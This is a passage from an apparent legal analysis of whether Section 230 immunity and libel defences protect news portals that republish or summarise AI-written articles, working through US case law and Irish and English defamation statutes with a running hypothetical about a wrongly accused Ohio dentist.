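The court that decided Zeran narrowed its position in 2022, in Henderson v. Source for Public Data. The defendants ran a website that collected court and other official records and sold reports on people. The plaintiffs sued them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on such reports. The court held that a claim treats a defendant as a publisher only if it would impose liability for passing on information and the liability depends on something improper in the content, such as a falsehood. Section 230 therefore did not block a claim that the company had failed to give people a copy of their own file.

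That part of the decision does not help the Ohio dentist, because a libel claim is about passing on a falsehood, but another part might help. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had stripped detail out of criminal records and substituted its own summaries, which misled readers about the charges. If so, the judges held, the company had contributed to the inaccuracy and was a provider of the reports. A portal that cuts articles to fit a screen could run into the same problem. If the supplier's last paragraph explains that the dentist was only a witness, and the portal's software drops it, the portal has arguably created the falsehood by omission.

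A site may also lose immunity for content it recommends. In 2021 Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allowed her mother's suit to go ahead in August 2024. It relied on Moody v. NetChoice, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court had described a platform's choices about what to show as the platform's own expression. The judges concluded that TikTok's recommendation was therefore its own speech, not information that somebody else provided. They suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

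Other courts have not followed this reasoning. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that arranging other people's posts in a feed is a traditional editorial function, which Section 230 protects even if software does it. An Illinois court in Byrd v. Google, one of the rulings in Goldman's collection, dismissed a claim over articles that appeared in search results because Google had not written them. The reasoning in Anderson is also open to a serious objection, because an editor who decides to publish a letter is expressing something too, yet courts have protected that decision since Zeran. Taken to its conclusion, Anderson's argument would leave immunity only for services that do not select content, which is the position Congress set out to abolish in 1996.

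In *Shoot the Messenger*, a student note in the Cardozo Law Review's online edition, Heinkele (2025) proposes a middle course in which a service would lose immunity only if its algorithm were so suggestive that it generated a message of its own. A search engine's filter would not usually do that. Courts would have to decide how suggestive an algorithm must be to meet that test.

A court that fully accepted Anderson would still have to decide what a portal's recommendation of the false court report means. At most, the portal has told the reader that the story is worth reading. The accusation of fraud remains the supplier's, so the dentist would need to persuade the court that recommending an article amounts to repeating what is in it. The claims in Anderson did not raise this problem, because they concerned the danger of showing the video to a child and did not depend on any false statement.

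### A defence, but no right to avoid a trial

The value of the protection also depends on when a portal can use it. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled in August that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give immunity from suit. Judge Nguyen's opinion is based on a rule about when defendants can appeal. They normally have to wait for a final judgment, but those with a right not to stand trial can appeal earlier, because a later appeal could not restore that right.

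Nguyen compared Section 230 with laws in which Congress had expressly granted immunity from suit. One antitrust provision uses the phrase "immunity from suit" and specifies that this includes the cost and burden of gathering evidence and going to trial. Section 230 contains nothing similar. She also pointed out that the sentence Meta relied on, which says "no cause of action may be brought", was not in the original House bill. It was added late, among changes that the congressional negotiators called "minor modifications". The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the question, had reached the same result in 2016.

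Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law works by ending weak cases early. He quotes the Ninth Circuit's 2008 Roommates.com decision, in which Judge Kozinski warned against making websites "face death by ten thousand duck-bites", and notes that more than 3,000 suits can now proceed against Meta and other companies. The EFF accuses the Ninth Circuit panel of ignoring that decision, in which the full court wrote that the law must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles".

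The panel did cite Roommates.com several times, though not for that passage. Kozinski was explaining how judges should resolve close cases, and the question of whether a defendant could appeal early was not before him. Nguyen's reading of the precedents on appeals is therefore sound. The critics' stronger argument is that it defeats much of the law's purpose. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), from a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, welcomes the ruling as a blow to the technology giants.

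Platforms still have some ways to end claims early. The trial judge in the Meta litigation had already dismissed some claims under Section 230. A judge can also allow an early appeal on a disputed point of law, although the judge in that litigation had refused Meta's request for one. In state courts, the rules depend on state law. Chabot could appeal at once because a Texas statute against suits that punish free speech gave him that right. In the Ben Ezra case, according to the Internet Law Treatise's *Ben Ezra, Weinstein, and Co. v. America Online, Inc*, the trial judge had suspended evidence gathering while considering AOL's motion, and held that Section 230 gave AOL "immunity from the burdens of discovery". A judge in California can still order such a pause, but a defendant there can no longer easily claim it as a right.

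### A portal with a paid AI supplier

Suppose a portal pays a news site for a feed of machine-written court reports, including the false one about the Ohio dentist. The portal shows that report in full under the news site's headline. It knows that the news site uses AI and employs no editors, and it does nothing when the dentist complains.

On the existing cases the portal should win. Blumenthal covers the payment and the contractual control, Zeran covers the ignored complaint, and Monsarrat covers the copying. The dentist cannot avoid this result by suing for careless choice of supplier instead of libel, since Zeran tried to recast his claim as negligence and failed. Courts have also resisted any legal duty to check what others supply. Nguyen restated in the Meta ruling that Section 230 bars claims that would oblige a service to monitor third-party content, and the Fifth Circuit likewise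 held that it overrides a Texas law's requirement that platforms monitor and filter what they carry. Even a judgment against the supplier might not force the portal to remove the article. Goldman's collection includes a 2025 California ruling that protects a site's refusal to remove a post after a court has found it libellous.

The answer could change in the Third Circuit if the portal's software had pushed the story into readers' feeds, although the dentist would still have to show that the recommendation itself was defamatory. It could change in Texas if the portal had reworded the headline. If the article used her photograph, she might also sue for the commercial use of her image. Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that exception covers such state-law rights. Such a claim would seldom succeed, because news reports are usually exempt.

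Her best chance is probably to show that the portal and the supplier worked together. EZ Lynk's system let drivers install other companies' software that defeats their cars' emission controls. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, refused to apply Section 230 at the start of the case against EZ Lynk. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had recruited some of those companies and worked with them before its launch, which would make it partly responsible for what they produced. Goldman objects that every app store works with its developers, and the same is true of portals and their suppliers. Advising a supplier on file formats should be harmless, but asking for 500 crime stories a day about named local people, at a price plainly too low to cover any checking, looks more like ordering the product.

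The dentist would need the contract and the companies' messages to prove an arrangement like that. If a California judge thinks her allegations are specific enough to let her request those documents, the portal will normally have to hand them over before it can appeal.

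## When does a platform's own AI make republished content the platform's speech?

A portal that shows a supplier's article unchanged can argue that someone else provided every word. It loses at least part of that argument when its own model writes the headline or a paragraph answering a reader's question. Section 230 does not protect a company for content that it was responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing. The dispute is therefore about how much a platform's software can do to other people's text before the platform becomes one of that text's providers.

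American courts have not yet decided when an AI summary counts as the platform's own speech. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring called this an issue of first impression and gave AI summaries of user reviews as an example. Judges will have to work from an older test about editing, a few cases about search engines and review sites, and two 2026 rulings on Meta's advertising tools. These suggest that a platform loses immunity when its model introduces a falsehood, but it is much less clear what happens when the model rewords someone else's falsehood.

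### The material contribution test

Congress did not define "development", and the word could be read to cover almost anything a website does with a post, including displaying it. The leading attempt to narrow it is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then say what they wanted in a housemate. Two fair housing groups argued that this broke housing discrimination laws.

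The court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by choosing questions that users had to answer before they could join. It kept its immunity for an open box headed "Additional Comments", where users wrote whatever they liked, some of it openly discriminatory. The company eventually won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

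Judge Kozinski's opinion gives an example that also fits automated summaries. A website that corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length remains immune. But if the user wrote that somebody "did not steal the artwork" and the website removes the word "not", the website has created the libel, even though every remaining word is the user's. The amount of editing is therefore a poor guide to immunity, since deleting one word can end it and cutting half an article may not.

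A company can also contribute materially without writing or editing anything. Accusearch sold people's private telephone records through a website, Abika.com, and argued that the outside researchers who obtained the records had provided them. In FTC v. Accusearch (2009), the Tenth Circuit rejected that defence because Accusearch had solicited orders for records that it knew to be confidential and had paid the researchers to get them. The court held that a service is responsible if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". A portal that instructed its model to write the most incriminating headline an article could support would be in a similar position, and the written instruction could be used as evidence.

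In Jones v. Dirty World (2014), the Sixth Circuit held that a website does not become responsible for users' posts by selecting them, refusing to remove them or appearing to endorse them. Users of the gossip site TheDirty.com had posted sexual allegations about Sarah Jones, a teacher and professional football cheerleader. Nik Richie, who ran the site, published a small share of the submissions and added his own remarks beneath them. The court threw out a $338,000 jury verdict for Jones. Richie's own remarks were not immune, but she had not sued over those. An aggregator's AI headline should likewise be treated separately from the article, so the portal could be immune for the article but liable for the headline.

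### Snippets, star ratings and map pins

Platforms have better precedents in cases about software that reworks what other people supply. The most useful is O'Kroley v. Fastcase. Colin O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion after he searched for his own name on Google and found a result that read "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N . . . Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". As Eric Goldman's blog explains in *Search Engine Snippets Protected By Section 230* (2016), the linked page was a digest of Texas court decisions that summarised a child indecency case and then listed an unrelated lawsuit of O'Kroley's. Google's software had taken words from both entries and joined them with dots.

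In *Colin O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc, et al* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune even though it had kept the result up after O'Kroley complained. Judge Sutton's short opinion treated the software's changes, such as removing spaces and altering the font, as ordinary editorial work. The ruling is generous, because the digest never suggested that O'Kroley had harmed a child. That suggestion arose only because the software put the two extracts side by side. The opinion hardly deals with this joining, so it is weaker support for immunity than its result suggests.

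In Kimzey v. Yelp (2016), a locksmith argued that Yelp had made a customer's bad review its own by displaying it with a star rating. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the stars only combine users' ratings into a single figure. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), legitimate locksmiths complained that search engines turned the vague locations given by fraudulent competitors into precise pins on a map, which made the fraudsters look local. The D.C. Circuit held that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were immune because a neutral algorithm had only translated the fraudsters' information into a picture.

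All three rulings protect automated changes that nobody reviewed, so a platform does not lose immunity just because it uses software, or even AI. Crowell & Moring cite Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a platform kept its protection when it moderated posts with generative AI. But star ratings and map pins can express only a few things. Yelp's software could get an average wrong, but it could not accuse the locksmith of a crime that no customer had mentioned. A language model can write any sentence, including one that none of its sources supports.

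### Is a model's sentence "provided by another"?

Law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a company is itself the provider of what its model composes. A model learns words and phrases from other people's writing, but so do human authors, who are still responsible for the sentences they put together. Words such as "convicted" and "fraud" are harmless until somebody combines them with a name. Volokh contrasts this output with search snippets, which repeat words found on a page.

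*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) supports this with an example. An early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a Stanford professor and co-author of the paper, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written articles on trade secrets, and the model had apparently associated his name with the subject. When a claim has no earlier source, it is hard to see who "another" provider could be. The paper opposes both immunity for everything a model produces and broad liability, and argues that the answer should depend on how a system works, including whether it only quotes or writes its own text.

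Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, also concluded in 2023 that a model's developer is a co-creator of the output and so falls outside Section 230. But he warned that if any prompt could lead to a lawsuit, companies would restrict their products and smaller ones could not afford to compete. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also suggested that it does not cover generative AI. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, but Cox and Wyden's view fits the law's wording.

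Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied to Perault in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She compared a chatbot to the Additional Comments box, because it produces nothing until a user types something and does not push users towards unlawful requests. She also argued that its output is other people's information, rearranged by an algorithm, much like a search snippet. Courts had protected Google's automatic suggestions of search terms, reasoning that they only reflect what other websites and users have connected with a name.

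O'Kroley supports the second of these arguments more than critics usually allow. If Google was immune when its software joined two unrelated court entries with an ellipsis, a platform can argue that joining them with a verb should not be treated so differently. The argument also suits an AI summary better than it suits a chatbot that answers from its training alone, because the summary draws on particular pages that a court can read. The best reply is that the snippet in O'Kroley was visibly a set of fragments with a link to the original, so readers could see that something was missing, while a fluent sentence doesn't show them that.

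The comparison with a comment box works only for some requests. If a user asks a chatbot to write that a neighbour is an embezzler, the accusation is the user's. But a reader who asks a search engine "is this dentist any good?" has not accused anyone, and when a portal's software puts a headline on an article, no user has requested anything. Miers came close to conceding this in the comments below her article. She said the remixing argument was not the strongest, preferred the argument about the user's prompt, and wrote "who knows" about an AI that acts without human prompting.

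Her practical concern is that developers would have to anticipate every harmful query, and that people could bait a model into producing something to sue over. Baiting is less of a threat in defamation, because a claimant must show that someone else read the statement, and courts are unsympathetic to people who solicited the libel themselves. The cost of defending against honest but weak claims is a more serious problem.

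EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230*, a short 2026 policy paper, takes a position in between. It describes a spectrum from harmful content that a user creates, for which the company is immune, to content to which the company has materially contributed. The EFF would protect a tool that only gathers existing information, as a search engine does, even if the information is defamatory, because it was already published elsewhere. It would not protect a company whose tool fabricates something harmful. Some outputs blend the two, and the EFF wants courts to work through them case by case before Congress legislates.

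This is a sensible reading of the older cases, but the phrase "already published elsewhere" does not settle the most common kind of error in summaries, which is connecting published statements that no source had connected. O'Kroley's snippet did this with two pieces of published text.

### Meta's advertising tools

American courts have come closest to applying the test to text from a platform's own model in two rulings of 24 March 2026. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco issued both, with different outcomes.

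The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta were investors who had lost money on China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. Scammers had run ads on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known financial figures, such as Savita Subramanian of Bank of America, appeared to promote free investment groups. The ads sent people who clicked to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers urged them to buy the shares. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week and then collapsed to 15 cents. The investors alleged losses of more than $300 million.

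The investors argued that Meta had helped make the advertisements through three tools. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Flexible Format chooses the images and layout that Meta predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's own images, text and buttons into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter or add images. They said the scammers had used these tools to produce at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisements alone.

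Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who prompted Advantage+ Creative to write an advertisement asking whether people were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced advertisements with that pitch, and others that offered an escape from living "paycheck to paycheck" through "our proven system", phrases the journalist had not supplied. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the offending content. Seeborg accepted that the tools would not have written the text without the scammers' ideas, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta". If the allegations were true, Meta had generated some of the false statements itself.

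The ruling has limits as a precedent. It comes from a single trial judge, who at that stage had to accept the investors' account as true. One passage also goes further than the facts required. It cites Forrest v. Meta, a 2024 case about fake cryptocurrency endorsements, as accepting that a platform can lose immunity by optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more clicks. Applied to news, that could cover any portal that picks the photograph most likely to draw readers, which is hard to reconcile with the snippet and map cases. The model's new text is a stronger ground for denying immunity. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading the decision that way, so that Section 230 protects word-for-word copies of a user's or website's text but not a model's new material.

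Seeborg also allowed the investors to argue that Meta knew about the fraud. He thought the advertisements "facially ridiculous", and he was unimpressed by Meta's reply that its review was largely automated, because Meta had chosen that method. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, objects in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) that this penalises Meta for using automated review when it could have had no review at all. Prodigy faced much the same problem in 1995, when a court treated it as a publisher partly because it filtered bad language. Goldman adds that Seeborg never properly examined what it means for a machine to know something.

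In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), financial advisers sued Meta in the Northern District of California after scammers used their names and faces to promote a stock. They argued that Meta had developed the message by using its algorithms to show it to more people, though they did not allege that Meta had written any of the advertisements. Judge Seeborg held that Meta had only helped with distribution and that Section 230 barred most of the claims. The scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements, and Meta's delivery tools worked the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. A month later the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of claims that Facebook had spread content inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026) reports that the court did so because third parties had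 written the content.

Neither group of plaintiffs has got much further. In June Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in the Northern District of California, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), under a 1998 law that keeps large securities fraud claims based on state law out of court. The argument that had defeated Section 230 now worked against the investors, because if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was a securities case. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits, involving nearly $30 million in losses according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The investors' defeat would not help a portal in a libel case, because they lost under the 1998 law, which has nothing to do with defamation, and not because of the March reasoning on Section 230.

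The advisers filed a new complaint and dropped their claims about the advertisements. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they now accept that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats, which Meta calls a "fatal" concession. At a hearing in August, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. No final ruling has been reported.

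Bouck is in one way easier for the platform than a case about an AI headline. The scammers wanted fraudulent advertisements and chose to use Meta's tools, so Meta could at least argue that the tools carried out someone else's plan. A newspaper doesn't ask a portal to put a false headline on its accurate report. Bouck is harder for the platform in another way, because Meta's tool was meant to make a sales message more persuasive, whereas a summary is supposed to stay close to its source.

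### One sentence, copied, shortened and merged

Suppose that the Ohio dentist is called Carol Finch, and that this time the newspaper gets the story right:

> Carol Finch gave evidence on Monday against her business partner, Neil Drake, whom the jury convicted of insurance fraud.

A portal first copies the sentence whole. Its model then shortens it to "Carol Finch gave evidence in an insurance fraud trial", which is less informative but still true. Finally, the model merges it with an accurate notice from the state dental board that a partner in Finch Drake Dental has lost his licence after a fraud conviction. The result is "Carol Finch, a partner in Finch Drake Dental, lost her licence after an insurance fraud conviction", which is false even though almost every element comes from one of the two sources.

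None of the judges or writers considered this example, so the table applies their reasoning to it.

| Theory | Where immunity ends | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Material contribution (Roommates.com, Dirty World) | Merging | The model's combination supplies the accusation |
| Snippet reasoning (O'Kroley) | Possibly nowhere | Google was immune when its software joined two unrelated entries, though it used their own words |
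| Volokh, Perault | Shortening | The model now composes the sentence |
| Henderson and colleagues | Depends on the design | Software that only quotes is treated separately from software that writes |
| EFF | Probably merging | No source reported that Finch had a conviction |
| Bouck | Merging | The platform's own tool generates the false statement |
| Miers | Possibly nowhere | The information comes from other people's pages |

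Volokh's and Perault's theories end immunity a step earlier than the material contribution test, but the difference has no effect in this example because the shortened sentence is true, so Finch has no libel claim. Immunity would matter if the model had shortened the original to "Carol Finch convicted of insurance fraud". That edit would be like removing the "not" in Kozinski's example, and every theory except the snippet reasoning and perhaps Miers's would end immunity at the shortening.

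The theories lead to different results when the newspaper makes the mistake. If it wrongly reports Finch's conviction, the portal's model might write "Jury finds Ohio dentist Carol Finch guilty of fraud". On Perault's view, the portal helped to create that sentence and is not immune. Under the material contribution test, the portal is probably immune because the newspaper was responsible for the accusation. The language of Bouck supports Finch because the platform's tool produced the new wording, but the tool in Bouck had also added false promises that the user never made.

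The answer depends largely on whether "information" in Section 230 means the accusation or the particular words. The accusation is the better reading, because courts have long let services edit other people's text without losing protection, and a rule about exact words would make a portal liable for replacing "convicted" with "found guilty". But the portal would still have to show that its model added nothing harmful. If the newspaper had reported only that the police were questioning Finch, a headline declaring her guilty would be the portal's own accusation.

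To tell these cases apart, a court would need the pages the model used and the exact text it produced. An answer may appear once, on one reader's screen, and the source pages may change the next day. Crowell & Moring advise platforms to document their systems so that they can show an output derives from what users wrote. Platforms need this evidence because they bear the burden of proving the defence. A claimant with a screenshot of the false sentence can get past an early motion to dismiss by showing a genuine dispute about where the sentence came from. A platform that has kept no record of its sources may be unable to prove that anyone else provided the accusation.

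## Without immunity, when is a republisher liable for a false story?

A portal that cannot rely on Section 230 has to defend itself under ordinary libel law, which starts from the rule that repeating a libel counts as making it (the republication rule). Crediting the source does not help. A newspaper that prints "according to a local news site, the dentist committed fraud" is treated as having accused her of fraud itself.

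The rule is less severe in practice. American claimants must prove that the defendant was at fault, and courts rarely find fault in a newspaper that trusted a good news agency. Ireland and England protect a republisher that can prove its own innocence, which is harder. No court appears to have applied these rules to a republished article written by AI, so the law on AI suppliers has to be inferred from cases about human ones.

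### The wire service defence

John Layne had been secretary to Edward Dennison, an Illinois congressman charged with possessing whiskey. In the summer of 1930 the Tampa Morning Tribune printed two dispatches from Washington, one from the Associated Press (AP) and one from Universal Service, reporting that Layne was under indictment too. Layne was not under indictment, and he sued the Tribune for $15,000.

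In *Layne v. Tribune Co* (1933), the Supreme Court of Florida explained that the republication rule rests on a presumption that anyone who repeats a libel endorses it. The judges thought this presumption did not fit a local paper printing national news, because readers knew that the paper had not written the dispatches. They also doubted that any newspaper could check every agency report and still publish on time. Layne therefore had to prove either that the Tribune had been at least careless or that the story had caused him actual harm, and he had done neither.

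Under the wire service defence, a republisher is not liable for a false story if it used a reputable source, had no reason to doubt the story, and did not change it in substance.

The fullest modern treatment is *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette* (1985), from the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. In June 1978 the state police dug up Kenneth Appleby's property in West Springfield, looking for bodies an informant had told them about. They found none, but AP and United Press International (UPI) had reported the search. Appleby, who was later convicted of kidnapping and rape, filed about 94 lawsuits over the coverage. His cases against four newspapers reached the state's highest court. Those papers had published some 48 articles about him, 44 of them copied word for word from the agencies.

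The court ruled for the newspapers, holding that in ordinary circumstances no jury could reasonably find a newspaper negligent for relying on a reputable wire service. Judges usually leave negligence to a jury, but this defence lets a newspaper win before trial. Appleby objected that these papers were close enough to West Springfield to check the facts themselves. The judges replied that if nearby papers had to check, editors would have to guess which stories a court might later consider easy to check, and smaller papers might give up on distant news.

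The newspapers' own staff wrote the other four articles. The court protected those too, because they accurately restated agency copy. For instance, AP had written that Appleby "claims he heads an international Nazi organization", and the Gazette wrote that he "may also have been a Nazi admirer".

The court said a newspaper might have to defend itself at trial if the story was so improbable or inconsistent that the newspaper should have doubted it, or if the newspaper knew, or had reason to know, of outside facts that cast doubt on it. How easily the newspaper could have checked the story would then become relevant.

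Courts judge a republisher's liability separately from its source's. When the Boston Herald accused veterinarian Mark Reilly of neglecting a terrier, AP sent its members a condensed version of the story. In 2003, in *Reilly v. Associated Press & Others*, the Massachusetts Appeals Court revived Reilly's claim against the Herald but upheld the judgment for AP.

### Negligence and actual malice

The judges in *Layne* had to work around a common law that presumed malice. In 1974 the US Supreme Court went further, holding in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* that states may set their own standard of liability for libelling private people "so long as they do not impose liability without fault". Most states chose negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care to check whether a statement is true. Other publishers' practices are evidence of what care is reasonable, but they are not conclusive,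 because a whole industry can be careless.

Justice White, dissenting in Gertz, argued that a publisher is never really without fault, because it circulated a falsehood that it "was not required to publish". His argument fits an aggregator well, since nobody forces a portal to carry a particular supplier. The majority answered that publishers who had to guarantee every fact would also hold back true stories.

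Public officials and public figures must meet a higher standard, actual malice, by proving that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court created this rule for officials in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about an advertisement that contained errors. Stories in the newspaper's own files would have exposed the errors, but the Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the claimant had to show the state of mind of the employees responsible for the advertisement.

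*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) defined recklessness in a case that also involved repeating someone else's words. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read out on television a union member's sworn answers, which falsely implied that a deputy sheriff had taken money from a union boss. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of the matter, had not checked the accusation, and believed he was not responsible because he was only quoting. The Supreme Court ruled for him. It held that a defendant is reckless only if he "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of what he published, and that failing to investigate does not by itself prove such doubts.

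The justices conceded that such a test might reward ignorance, so they added that a defendant's claim of good faith is unlikely to be persuasive if he made the story up, relied entirely on an anonymous phone call, or had "obvious reasons to doubt" the informant. In June 2026, in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.*, the Court declined to reconsider the actual malice rule. Thomas (2026) dissented with Justice Gorsuch, arguing that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history.

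The Ohio dentist had only given evidence at a trial, so she would almost certainly count as a private person and would need to prove negligence. A senator named in the same article would have to prove actual malice.

### Innocent publication in Ireland and England

Irish and English law put the burden of proving innocent publication on the republisher. Under section 27 of Ireland's Defamation Act 2009, defendants have this defence if they prove that they were not the author, editor or publisher of the statement, took reasonable care, and neither knew nor had reason to believe that they were helping to publish a libel. Section 1 of England's Defamation Act 1996 has the same three conditions.

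An aggregator will struggle to meet the requirement that it was not the author, editor or publisher. Under the English Act, any business that issues material to the public is a publisher, and anyone with editorial responsibility for the decision to publish is an editor. Both Acts exempt a company that only operates a system through which others make statements available. Microsoft would find it hard to fit that description in Dave Fanning's case, because it licensed BNN's articles and has human reviewers who help choose what MSN shows. No Irish court has decided the point.

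The two Acts also differ on whose previous conduct counts. When an English court assesses reasonable care, it must consider the previous conduct of the author, editor or publisher, which would include an AI supplier's history of invented stories. The Irish Act refers to the previous conduct of the defendant, so a portal that had ignored earlier complaints would have difficulty showing reasonable care. An Irish court could consider the supplier's record only as part of the circumstances of the publication.

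Ireland's *Defamation (Amendment) Act 2026* did not change section 27, but it abolished juries in High Court defamation cases, so a judge will decide whether a portal's checks were reasonable. *Key defamation changes come into effect*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, explains that the Act also created a defence for broadcasters of live programmes who took "reasonable steps and prudent precautions" to prevent a libel. That test would suit an automated news feed quite well, but the defence covers only live programmes.

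### Can a site with thousands of unreviewed articles be a reputable source?

The newspapers in Appleby proved AP's and UPI's reputations with uncontradicted sworn statements. A new site that publishes thousands of articles without review could hardly produce similar evidence, because nobody there checks whether the stories are true. Volume alone should not disqualify it, since the big agencies also publish a lot. The Florida judges had in mind an agency "engaged in collecting and reporting the news", and a site whose software paraphrases other outlets does not collect news.

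A portal might argue that BNN looked reputable because well-known newspapers had linked to it. But a link shows only that a journalist found one story useful, and a portal that signs a contract with a supplier can ask who edits the copy.

The judges in Appleby feared the burden of checking every story, but that concern is also weaker here because a portal can investigate a supplier once and then review its record from time to time. A court could refuse the defence to a portal that never asked whether its supplier had editors, without requiring anyone to check each article. That seems the most likely outcome, though no court has ruled on it.

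However, these cases do not require a human author. A machine-written feed with years of accurate football results could reasonably qualify as a reputable source for them. A portal could infer little from that record about whether to trust the same supplier's reports of criminal trials.

AI-written material can also come from a trusted source. MediaWrites' *Authors versus algorithms* mentions two major American publishers that apologised for printing a summer reading list written with AI. An aggregator that copied a libel from such a publisher would have a strong wire service defence, provided it had no sign that anything was wrong.

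### Does knowing that AI makes mistakes count as a reason to doubt an article?

In The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025), the media lawyer Bernard Rhodes compared AI text to wire copy. He thought it unclear whether journalists who use AI tools can rely on the wire service defence, because the tools are known to make mistakes. The question is harder for a portal, which receives a finished article and may not know how the supplier wrote it.

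A supplier's general fallibility cannot be enough to make a republisher liable, or the defence would never have existed. The Florida court accepted that libels "occasionally creep into the best regulated agencies". The exceptions in Appleby also depend on something being wrong with the particular story. If very few of a supplier's articles are defamatory, knowing that AI makes mistakes gives a republisher little reason to suspect any one of them.

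A portal can also be negligent without having reason to doubt a particular article. A jury could decide that a reasonable portal would not run crime reports about named private people from a supplier without editors, or would at least have someone check the reports. The Massachusetts court held that an accusation of serious crime does not by itself oblige a newspaper to verify a story, but it was discussing news agencies with excellent reputations, and its reasoning does not easily extend to a supplier with no such reputation.

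If the plaintiff is a public figure, a republisher's general knowledge that AI makes mistakes would almost certainly not prove actual malice, which requires serious doubts about the statement itself. Bad experience with the particular supplier is much better evidence. In St. Amant, the Supreme Court noted that nothing showed the defendant had had an "unsatisfactory experience" with his informant. A portal manager who has already removed several invented stories from one supplier has had such an experience.

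A label such as "written by AI, may contain errors" might not protect a portal. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation* (2025) quotes Eugene Volokh's point that people can sue over rumour and gossip, even though everyone knows they are unreliable. The label could even help the claimant by showing that the portal had doubts about the story's accuracy. A Georgia court was more forgiving towards OpenAI in 2025. According to the law firm Benesch, the court did not want to penalise a company for a problem the company was trying to solve. A portal that had made no effort to reduce its suppliers' errors could not rely on that reasoning.

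### What if nobody reads the article before it appears?

Automatic intake helps a portal defend against a claim by a public figure. Under Sullivan, the claimant has to show actual malice in the people responsible for publication, and if software takes in an article and displays it, no employee had doubts about it. Evidence in the portal's systems, such as a contradictory article from another supplier, would not be enough unless someone at the portal knew about it.

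A claimant might look instead at whoever set up the feed. Joseph Meadows, another lawyer The Daily Record interviewed, suggests that when a system is largely autonomous, courts may examine what its developers knew or should have known when they designed it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard and would not satisfy the actual malice rule. But if an executive knew that a supplier regularly invented accusations and left the feed running, a court could reasonably call that reckless even if the executive never saw the article in question, because relying on such a supplier is little better than relying on an anonymous phone call. No court has decided this. Judge Seeborg's impatience with Meta's reliance on automated review in the Bouck case suggests that some judges would be receptive, although that was not a libel case.

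Automatic intake is more likely to hurt the portal when the plaintiff is a private person. Negligence depends on what a reasonable publisher would have noticed, so the portal gains nothing by having nobody review stories. An American court following Appleby could treat the mismatch between text and photograph in the Fanning story as a reason for a publisher to doubt it, and send the case to a jury. The portal could point out that other aggregators also publish without reading, but that is only evidence of custom.

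In Ireland and England, automation makes one condition of the defence easier to meet and another harder. A portal whose software displays whatever suppliers send looks more like the operator of a system than an editor, but the lack of any check makes it harder to prove reasonable care. Hiring people to approve each article would improve the portal's care but probably make it an editor, which ends the defence. The safest approach is to select suppliers carefully, remove stories quickly after complaints and otherwise make no decisions about individual articles. It is undecided whether an Irish or English court would accept that a commercial news portal can meet both conditions this way.

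## What have the first defamation suits over AI output decided?

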